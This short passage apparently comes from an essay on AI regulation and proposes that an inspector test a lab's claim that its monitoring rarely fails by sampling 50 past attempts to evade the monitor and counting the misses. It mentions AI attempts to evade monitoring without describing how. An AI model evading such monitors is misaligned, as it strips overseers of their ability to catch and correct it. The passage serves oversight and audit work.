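To avoid repeating the Nimrod mistake, a regulator would have to check some of the entries against data before an accident. For example, if a lab rates a failure of its monitoring "very unlikely", an inspector could pick 50 past attempts to evade the monitor and count how many it missed.
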